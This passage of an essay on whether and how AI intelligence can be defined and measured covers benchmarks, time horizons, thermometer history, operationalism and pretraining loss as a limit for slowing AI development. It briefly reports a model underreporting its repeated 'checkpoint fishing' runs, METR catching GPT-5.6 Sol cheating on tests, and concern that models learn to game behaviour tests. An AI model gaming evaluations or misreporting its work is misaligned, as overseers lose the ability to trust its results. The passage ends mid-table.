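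Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models, Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of that method, but still fell short of the original. According to Owen and Bye, this suggests that the models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

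This was only one task, and the models that had no knowledge of the method were not the newest. But other work suggests the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among the agents' current limitations, but does not settle whether better training could overcome them.

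### Tests of film work

Tests of film work mostly cover parts of the job. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, including producers and directors, and film and video editors. Experts compare an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The public set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so a result for producers could easily be off by 20 percentage points depending on which tasks were sampled. Each task also comes with instructions and the necessary files, whereas a producer has to find out what needs doing.

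The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as video production, animation and architecture. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept each system's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Common faults included missing files and videos that stopped too early. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But it shows that the same generation of models could do very well on science questions while failing nearly all of these jobs.

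Public contests, such as the one run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, also rank video generators by having people watch two clips made from the same instructions and vote for the one they prefer. The clips last only seconds, so the votes don't measure whether a generator could keep a character's motives consistent through a ninety-minute film or raise the money to make one.

A score of 50% would mean something different on each of these tests:

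| Test | What decides success | What 50% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problems (Chandra and colleagues) | A known answer | Half the answers are right |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | Gain in a trained model's performance | Half the gain of the human method |
| GDPval | An expert's preference | A tie with professionals, on average |
| Remote Labor Index | Whether a client would accept the work | Half the projects are good enough |
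| Video contests | Viewers' votes | A generator as popular as its average opponent |

Subtracting a film score from a physics score does not measure a gap in intelligence. Comparing rankings is safer, but the same systems must take both tests, and there is no film production result to match Astra's physics result.

### Time horizons

A time horizon avoids some of these problems by using the same unit everywhere. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR first times people on a large set of tasks, or estimates how long the tasks would take them. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%:

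*success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))*

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. Task length is the time a person would need, though the system might finish in minutes. With a horizon of 8 hours and *b* = 0.6, a system should complete about 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks.

METR's main estimates come from software tasks, and even there they can now depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not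 consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen and clicking were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's driving software was growing more slowly, doubling less than once a year. These estimates were rough and concern models that are now old, but they show that abilities can improve at similar rates while remaining at very different levels.

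Much of a producer's work has no time horizon. Someone can time people drawing up a shooting schedule and check whether an AI system's schedule works. But to find the horizon for choosing scripts, a tester would need a way to tell whether a choice had succeeded. Human working time isn't always a good measure of difficulty either. A scientist may spend a week waiting for cells to grow, which takes no skill.

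### Easy questions that models get wrong

In November 2026, Google released a test designed to find failures on easy questions. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes its 544 elementary questions, which use text and images and cover 20 basic abilities. One question requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average dropped to 86%. Random slips could cause a drop like that without any deep confusion. A model that slipped at random on 3% of its attempts would get about 14% of questions wrong at least once in five tries. Small random slips matter a great deal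 to a producer, who makes hundreds of simple decisions a week.

Visual perception, however, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so this figure partly reflects which weaknesses people had already found. Even so, the profile is strange by human standards, because a person who could work out physics at the edge of current research could almost certainly read the colours on a sign.

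Models can have a general factor even if each is very strong in one domain and weak in another, because a general factor concerns how models compare with one another. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in physics and 20, 40 and 60 in vision. Each scores 30 points higher in physics, but the models that do better in physics also do better in vision, so the correlation is perfect. Even with a general factor, a model's strengths may be in different domains from a person's.

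### Checkable answers or separate intelligences

Models do best where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers can do this quickly with millions of mathematics problems, but not with films, because someone would have to make each film and find an audience for it. How models learn could therefore explain the gap between their abilities in science and film, without assuming separate scientific and artistic intelligences.

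If the gap follows domains, a model that is good at physics calculations should also be good at choosing physics problems, and one that is bad at judging scripts should also be bad at scheduling a shoot. If it follows checkability, skill at calculation should rise with skill at scheduling, and skill at choosing problems with skill at choosing scripts. Physicists describe models that calculate superbly but have dull taste in problems, which fits checkability better, but these are informal impressions and cover only the physics half of the comparison.

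Models also fail at some tasks whose answers are easy to check. They still misread the colour of a letter on a neon sign, which is as easy to check as a sum. Perception looks like a partly separate ability, or at least one that improves with different training. Models also did badly on the training method in Epoch AI's test, even though a computer could calculate the score. Each check there required an expensive training run, and the result varied by chance. Models learn much less from answers that are slow, expensive or noisy to check, even if the check is objective.

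How easily results can be checked may better explain which gaps close quickly. Every model failed at the games in ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but by September Astra had almost perfect scores in one setup. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This works well when an environment follows exact rules and responds to every move, but it would probably help less with a task like dealing with a nervous investor.

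How easily work can be checked also affects how well people can measure AI's abilities. Good tests of film production barely exist, so nobody knows how far models lag there, and some of the apparent gap may reflect a lack of evidence. A model could already be better than most producers at choosing scripts, but it would take years of releases to show this because the results depend so much on a few hits.

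Pluralism could still be right. Judging well when there is no quick way to check the answer might be a separate ability that scientists and producers share. If so, a studio would learn more about an AI system's judgement by asking experienced scientists about the research questions it chooses than from its score on physics calculations.

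## Whether a definition must come before a measurement

A government that wants to track machine intelligence might ask researchers to agree on a definition before it pays for any tests. Wang (2022) supports this order in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, calling a clear definition a precondition for comparing or measuring any property.

The history of the thermometer is evidence against the belief that something must be defined before it can be measured. People who want a definition first tend to hold this belief, and many also assume that a good definition will make measurement possible. Legg and Hutter's formula is evidence that a definition may not be enough.

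### Thermometers before a theory of heat

People built and improved thermometers for more than two centuries without knowing what heat was. For much of that time, many scientists thought it was a fluid called caloric, and thermometers stayed in use after physicists abandoned that theory.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he couldn't find out what the degrees on thermometers meant, because each maker followed his own standard. Makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, list 22 proposed fixed points from about 1600 to 1771, including the first night frost, melting butter, the greatest summer heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

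Boiling water was a better choice, but its temperature varied too. Jean-André De Luc removed the air from water by shaking a flask of it for four weeks, and the water then didn't boil until 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead, because its temperature was much steadier. A century later, John Aitken discovered that this worked only because ordinary air is dusty. Without dust, steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

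Scientists had no thermometer to check whether a fixed point always had the same temperature, so they used thermoscopes, which show which of two things is hotter but don't give a number. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch. But if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope gives a single reading for that water, so people came to trust it over their hands. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each new standard starts from an older one and can then correct it.

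Numbers brought a new problem. Suppose three makers mark the same freezing and boiling points and divide the distance between them into 100 equal parts, but each uses a different liquid. NYU gives these readings from Chang's book:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly as the temperature rises. Finding out which one would require already knowing the true temperature, which the thermometer was supposed to measure.

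De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. Mercury came closest, but De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

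In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers with almost no theory. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault used air for high temperatures.

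This kind of agreement can rule out a bad instrument, but it can't prove that an instrument is right, because all thermometers of one type could share an error. Agreement between very different instruments is more convincing. In 1837, according to NYU, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an electrical device and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that.

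People can measure something well before they have a good definition of it. Before anyone could define temperature well, though, everyone could feel that boiling water was hotter than snow, so it is fair to argue that a rough shared idea has to come first. Intelligence seems to meet this weaker condition. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports that when two psychologists surveyed two dozen experts on intelligence in 1986, they got two dozen different definitions, but it also finds that experts' definitions converge on certain core ideas.

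### Comparing intelligence tests with thermometers

Thermometers improved because instruments could be made to agree, some events happened at nearly the same temperature everywhere, and temperature obeyed simple laws. Intelligence tests have each of these advantages to some extent.

Different sets of human intelligence tests produce very similar general factors, but a high correlation between two measures doesn't show that their scales match. The mercury and water thermometer readings in the table correlate at 0.96, yet when one thermometer reads 50, the other reads 26. Similarly, two tests can rank test-takers in almost the same order and still differ a lot in the size of the gaps between them.

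AI tests sometimes fail Regnault's simpler check, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the setup. Testers can agree on a standard setup, just as a Royal Society committee recommended a standard air pressure for boiling water. The choice of pressure did little harm because scientists could calculate how the boiling point changed with pressure. Nobody has a similar rule for converting a model's score from one setup to another.

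Fixed points are harder to find. An IQ of 100 is the average score of a reference group, and that average moves. Chen cites research that found average scores rising by 5 to 25 points per generation, faster than many scholars believe intelligence itself has risen. Using this average as a fixed point is a bit like marking a thermometer by the greatest summer heat. AI researchers may be better off, because an exact copy of a model doesn't change. Epoch AI anchors its index to the scores of two models, which anyone could check as long as the companies keep those models available. But two fixed points don't show that the steps between them are equal, as makers of mercury and alcohol thermometers found.

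Intelligence falls furthest short of temperature in how reliably it predicts other quantities. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure by an amount that scientists can predict very closely. Intelligence scores predict other things much more loosely. In a meta-analysis that Chen cites, they correlated at 0.43 with scores on tests of complex problem solving, so either score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Epoch AI's index did far better at predicting the length of programming tasks that models could complete, but nobody has found a similar relationship for film production.

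### Intelligence as whatever the tests test

Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence is much more exact than any definition of temperature the early thermometer makers had, yet nobody can calculate its value for any real agent. A definition can therefore be clear and still not lead to a measurement. Someone who thinks definitions guarantee measurements could reply that a scientific definition should itself be a procedure for measuring.

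Bridgman had a practical reason to define concepts by how they are measured. In his laboratory he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he couldn't know what pressure he had reached until he had invented a new way to measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Under this view, called operationalism, anyone who has defined a concept already has a way to measure it, because the definition is the measuring procedure.

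In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He observed that people differ a lot in how well they do on an intelligence test, that their scores change little when they repeat it, and that a different test puts them in roughly the same order. He thought these facts gave psychologists something to study before they could say what intelligence was.

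The standard objection to strict operationalism is that every new test defines a new concept, as Bridgman accepted for length. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that this would leave science with an endless number of concepts of length and temperature, when science is supposed to connect things. Strict operationalism also makes it pointless to ask whether a test is any good. If an IQ test defined intelligence, a program built only to solve IQ puzzles would be highly intelligent, and nobody could object that the test had missed something.

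Boring's view was more modest than the slogan. He called his definition narrow, wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", and meant the definition to last only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He expected to extend it by checking what else the scores correlate with. He also thought each test measures some special ability as well as intelligence, and that combining many tests cancels out the special abilities. This assumes that different tests measure something in common, which a strict operationalist could not assume.

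Boring was careful to distinguish his definition of intelligence from the word's everyday meaning. The US Army's tests had put the average American adult's "mental age" at about 14, which alarmed people. Boring pointed out that the figure described only performance on the tests, and that skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. He mentioned competent army surgeons who got low scores. Yet he also wrote that intelligence is "largely predetermined at five years of age". Because his narrow definition used such a familiar word, many readers would have thought this claim was about far more than test scores.

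Psychologists later adopted something like Boring's modest version. They use an operational definition as a provisional tool and compare the results of several procedures, without claiming that any one procedure captures a concept's full meaning. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his famous statement went too far when taken out of context.

### A definition in dollars

OpenAI's public definition of AGI, based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is hard to test. But in 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a much more easily checked criterion, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus, 2026) describes this agreement, citing documents reported on by The Information.

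A $100 billion profit threshold is a very clear operational definition, because accountants know how to measure profit, which has a true zero and equal steps. But it is a very weak definition of intelligence. If a rival released a similar model at half the price, OpenAI's profits would fall even though its own models were as capable as before. A company could also earn $100 billion by selling a lot of something simple.

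Microsoft and OpenAI had a reason to want a numerical definition of AGI. Reaching AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI alone had the power to decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would announce AGI too early. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any such announcement, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived.

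Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their deal, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 under a cap and are, in OpenAI's words, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

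This doesn't prove that AGI is impossible to define, because the companies were also bargaining over cloud services and revenue. But they had billions of dollars at stake and many lawyers, and they still ended up choosing a calendar date over a definition.

### Carnap's test for a good definition

If neither an exact formula nor an easy measurement makes a definition good, people need some other way to choose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought it was a mistake to ask which definition of a vague everyday word is correct. He proposed replacing the word with a more exact concept and asking how satisfactory the replacement is. He called this explication, and he judged it by four criteria:

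- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are precise.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three allow, which makes this the least important.

One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The new concept differs from the old one, but zoologists can say much more that is true of all the animals it covers. Chen asks the reader to imagine defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. That definition is exact and simple, but it has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

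Chen applies the four criteria to six definitions:

| Intelligence as | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Easy to test, and very useful in psychology | Leaves out animals, infants and anyone else who can't take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | Nobody can say exactly what counts as complex |
| Maximising reward | Simple, and useful in AI research | Nobody knows how to compare a person's rewards with a machine's |
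| Adapting to environments | Close to a consensus among experts | Would make some viruses intelligent |
| Learning efficiently | Can be tested fairly well | Children learn faster than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
| Predicting | Explains a lot | Doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour |

Some of Chen's verdicts are less convincing than others. Chen argues that a reward-based definition favours greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now when waiting would earn her more. That is true only if someone adds up the rewards too early. Legg and Hutter count the total over time, so the child who waits would score higher. Chen also says defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes unlimited data and prior knowledge, but Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for using a lot of either.

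The criteria are still useful because they show what people disagree about. Someone who prefers IQ scores cares most about fruitfulness, and someone who objects that a cat can't take an IQ test cares about similarity. Carnap gives no rule for trading one criterion off against another, so two reasonable people could accept all four and choose different definitions.

People who disagree about what intelligence is might also be trying to define different things. Carnap found that people who argued about probability often had two concepts in mind, one about how strongly evidence supports a claim and one about how often something happens. Wang, like Chollet, separates how well a system solves problems now from how fast it improves. Suppose one AI system scores 80 on a test of film scheduling every month, while another scores 20, then 40, then 60. Wang would call the first more skilled and the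 second more intelligent. If he is right, some arguments about intelligence would go away once people used a different word for each concept.

In explication, people also revise a definition in light of the measurements it makes possible, much as they did with temperature. Nobody can tell in advance whether a concept will be fruitful, because that depends on the laws people later discover with it. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

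### Checking a test against a theory

With Cronbach and Meehl's idea of construct validity, psychologists can test something they can't yet fully define. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other things. Researchers who have found only a few of these laws know only roughly what the construct is, but they can still make predictions from those laws and check them.

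Suppose a studio has a test meant to measure an AI system's judgement about scripts. If the test works, experienced producers should score higher than newcomers, and scores shouldn't change much when someone renames the characters. Scores should also correlate more strongly with other tests of judgement than with typing speed. If one of these predictions fails, the test may be bad, the studio's theory of judgement may be wrong, or someone may have run the experiment badly. It usually takes a pattern of results to tell which.

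Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to show how measurement can begin without a finished definition. People started with the feeling of heat and found that a column of mercury roughly matched it. They came to trust the mercury more because it gave more regular results, and eventually a theory explained why it expanded. Intelligence tests went through the early part of this process. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test for children because its results agreed with teachers' opinions. By the 1950s, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers thought he was stupid, psychologists would usually look for reasons why the teachers might be wrong. But no theory explains intelligence scores in the way that the motion of molecules explains temperature.

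The figures in Bean and colleagues' review of AI benchmarks imply that at least 24% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure but gave no evidence that the benchmark measured it. Asking benchmark designers for definitions would not fix this, because most already provide them.

Gignac and Szodorai try to connect definitions with tests by defining artificial intelligence in two ways. Their abstract definition is a system's maximal capacity to achieve new goals using algorithms. For testing, they define it as the system's maximal capacity to complete new, standardised tasks that have objectively correct answers. They require the tasks to be new because doing well at a familiar task may only show achievement or expertise, which is what they think most AI systems had shown by 2024.

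The definition for testing is narrower than the abstract one. Producing a good film is a goal, and each film is new in some ways, but there is no objectively correct answer. A system that was very good at producing films would therefore be intelligent in the abstract sense, but it could not show this on any test that Gignac and Szodorai would accept. They could reasonably say that objective scoring makes tests more reliable, but someone would then have to show that success on tasks with correct answers predicts success on tasks without them.

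### Ranks without equal steps

Even a valid test might only rank systems. Notes from the Circus argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The essay criticizes a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If he is right, every tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence, which only makes sense if steps in intelligence can be equal in size.

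The essay uses the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which others they can scratch. Topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, but diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Anyone who treated the ranks as amounts would badly underestimate diamond's hardness.

The argument builds on work by the psychologist Joel Michell. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) says that to measure something, scientists must first show that it is a quantity and then build an instrument that estimates it. He thinks psychologists have mostly skipped the first step. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had a similar worry. He wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler because its results are numbers.

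This is a good argument against reading amounts into a ranking. It matters in practice because composite scores for AI systems are averages, and averages also depend on equal steps. But it doesn't show that intelligence is not a quantity, which is what the essay's title suggests. The Mohs example even supports the opposite view. Hardness was a quantity even when people could only rank it, and they can say that diamond is four times as hard as corundum only because they now have a better way of measuring it.

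Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, separates two complaints about measurement: that a particular test doesn't justify treating its scores as amounts, and that the property itself has no amounts. Medieval critics made the second complaint about heat, pointing out that putting two hot bodies together doesn't make a greater heat, whereas putting two rods end to end makes a greater length. They were right about the bodies, but temperature is a quantity anyway.

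Michell has a better argument for the second complaint. A property can have amounts only if the differences between its levels are all of the same kind. Suppose AI system B is better than system A because it can schedule a shoot, and system C is better than B because it can also tell a good script from a bad one. Perhaps C is more intelligent than B, and B more than A, but it may make no sense to ask which gap is bigger. Larroulet Philippi replies that optimists don't have to describe the property this way. A realist could say that scheduling and judging scripts both draw on one underlying capacity, and that the gaps are differences in that capacity. Larroulet Philippi adds that optimists then have to support this claim. That seems right, since temperature turning out to be a quantity doesn't show that every property with degrees is one.

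One kind of evidence would come from a method called conjoint measurement. The statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees with Michell that it applies directly to theories like Spearman's, in which a test score is the sum of a general ability and a more specific one, and complains that psychologists have conspicuously failed to do this kind of work. The method can test for equal steps using nothing but rankings. Take the simple theory that a system's success on a task depends on the system's ability plus the easiness of the task, and suppose three systems succeed this often:

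| System | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| B | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| C | 45% | 30% | 20% |

A beats B and B beats C on every task, so the ranking could hardly be clearer. But the theory can't be right:

1. A does better on the medium task than B does on the easy one (60% against 50%). So A's ability plus the medium task's easiness is more than B's ability plus the easy task's easiness.
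2. B does better on the hard task than C does on the medium one (40% against 30%). So B's ability plus the hard task's easiness is more than C's ability plus the medium task's easiness.
3. Add the two together and cancel what appears on both sides. A's ability plus the hard task's easiness must be more than C's ability plus the easy task's easiness.
4. A should therefore do better on the hard task than C does on the easy one. In fact A gets 42% and C gets 45%.

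No numbers for the abilities and tasks can fit these results. If real systems repeatedly passed this check, with enough attempts to rule out chance, that would be good evidence that their abilities lie on a scale with equal steps. The tasks would have to include both research and film production, since passing on programming tasks alone would support a scale only for programming.

It would also help if very different measures agreed about the size of the gaps, as Pouillet's instruments agreed about the freezing point of mercury. If a capability index, a test of learning efficiency and film producers' judgements all showed that the improvement from one model to the next was twice as large as the previous improvement, the agreement would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

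Wang suggests scoring a system by the percentage of other systems it beats, among those people have compared it with. This needs only rankings, so it avoids the problem of equal steps, but the score would depend on which other systems existed. An unchanged model might beat 90% of its rivals one year and only 40% the next.

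## Whether tracking risk requires a measure of intelligence

People who track AI risk are interested in intelligence because of the harm it might make possible. If they could watch for that harm directly, the lack of a satisfactory measure of intelligence would matter much less.

This became a practical problem in late 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary slowdown of AI development, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The companies then had to work out what should slow down.

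### Reasons to measure general capability

A system that is better at most things has more ways to do harm and may be harder to stop. If intelligence realists are right that one capacity underlies all these abilities, measuring it would give some warning of every danger at once. This fits the fear realists tend to have of a single system that surpasses people in every domain.

Testers can also check only for dangers they have thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, but nobody could be sure beforehand that these abilities would appear when they did. He expects stronger models to have more new abilities and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A general measure would at least show that something had changed. *Forecasting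 Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that go further by using a general score to predict how well AI agents will do on particular benchmarks.

A slowdown also needs a quantity. A company can't promise to go half as fast unless someone has decided how to measure its speed.

These are good reasons to want a broad measure, but it doesn't have to be a measure of intelligence. A smoke detector warns of fire by detecting smoke, which fires usually produce. A number that usually rose along with dangerous abilities could warn of risk in the same way.

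### Reasons to watch particular dangers

To leak an unreleased film, an AI system would need the ability to get past the studio's security, a connection to the studio's network, and a reason to do it, either its own or its user's. Intelligence contributes to the ability, but the studio controls much of the access. A high score in physics wouldn't show whether the system could persuade an editor to give it a password. Pluralists tend to expect separate harms in separate domains, so they have good reason to test for each harm.

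The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of this kind for biological weapons. Novices try to simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without an AI model, and testers compare how often they succeed. If 4 out of 40 novices succeeded without the model and 10 out of 40 with it, testers could conclude, without judging how intelligent the model was, that it had raised the success rate from 10% to 25%.

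Access is easier to track than ability, because a company can list the accounts and networks it has opened to its agents. Intentions are the hardest to track. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

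The claim that people can watch each danger directly is therefore only partly true so far. But a better intelligence score wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't show what a system was trying to do.

People can choose a measure for tracking risk without first deciding what intelligence is. A pluralist can use an average of many tests as a warning sign without believing that it measures anything real, and a realist can accept that the risk from an agent depends more on which passwords it has than on its score.

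### Predicting the next word as a measure of progress

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

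Perplexity expresses pretraining loss on another scale. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Testers then show it text that they kept out of the training data and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

Here *p₁* to *pₙ* are those probabilities. Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, so the loss is about 0.77. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, or about 2.15, which means slightly more uncertainty than in a choice between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

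OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki gives these levels:

| Loss | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

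In his view, pretraining creates most of a model's abilities, and later training mainly brings them out. Loss has also stayed useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a benchmark on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

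*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reports Ord's concern, doubts that it is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

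Some experimental evidence supports treating loss as a measure of ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, and that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level. But the models they compared all had the same training data, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens, and companies differ on all three. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that training data determines how a model's losses on different datasets and tasks relate to one another, so two companies' models could have equal loss on the same code and differ a lot on other data and tasks. Pachocki similarly warns that how well OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of what they trained on.

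The way a company divides text into tokens can change a model's loss per token even if its predictions are no better. Suppose two models predict the word "unbelievable" equally well, and the negative log probabilities of its tokens add up to 1.6 for each model. If one company splits the word into two tokens and the other splits it into four, the loss per token is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Dividing by the number of letters instead would make them equal. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has proposed a measure of this sort for comparing companies. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test data and the same tokens.

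Equal falls in loss may not mean equal gains in ability either. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so loss can't reach 0, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, which would make it hard to set a series of evenly spaced limits.

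It is also unclear how much a model's loss reveals about what it can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. This supports Pachocki's worry about surprises, but it also means that a company approaching 0.70 would know only that something might happen. A model's success at predicting OpenAI's code would be even less help in judging whether it could run a film crew.

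### A limit that would have stopped the weaker model first

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's figures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss isn't affected by reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

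His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the same ones:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
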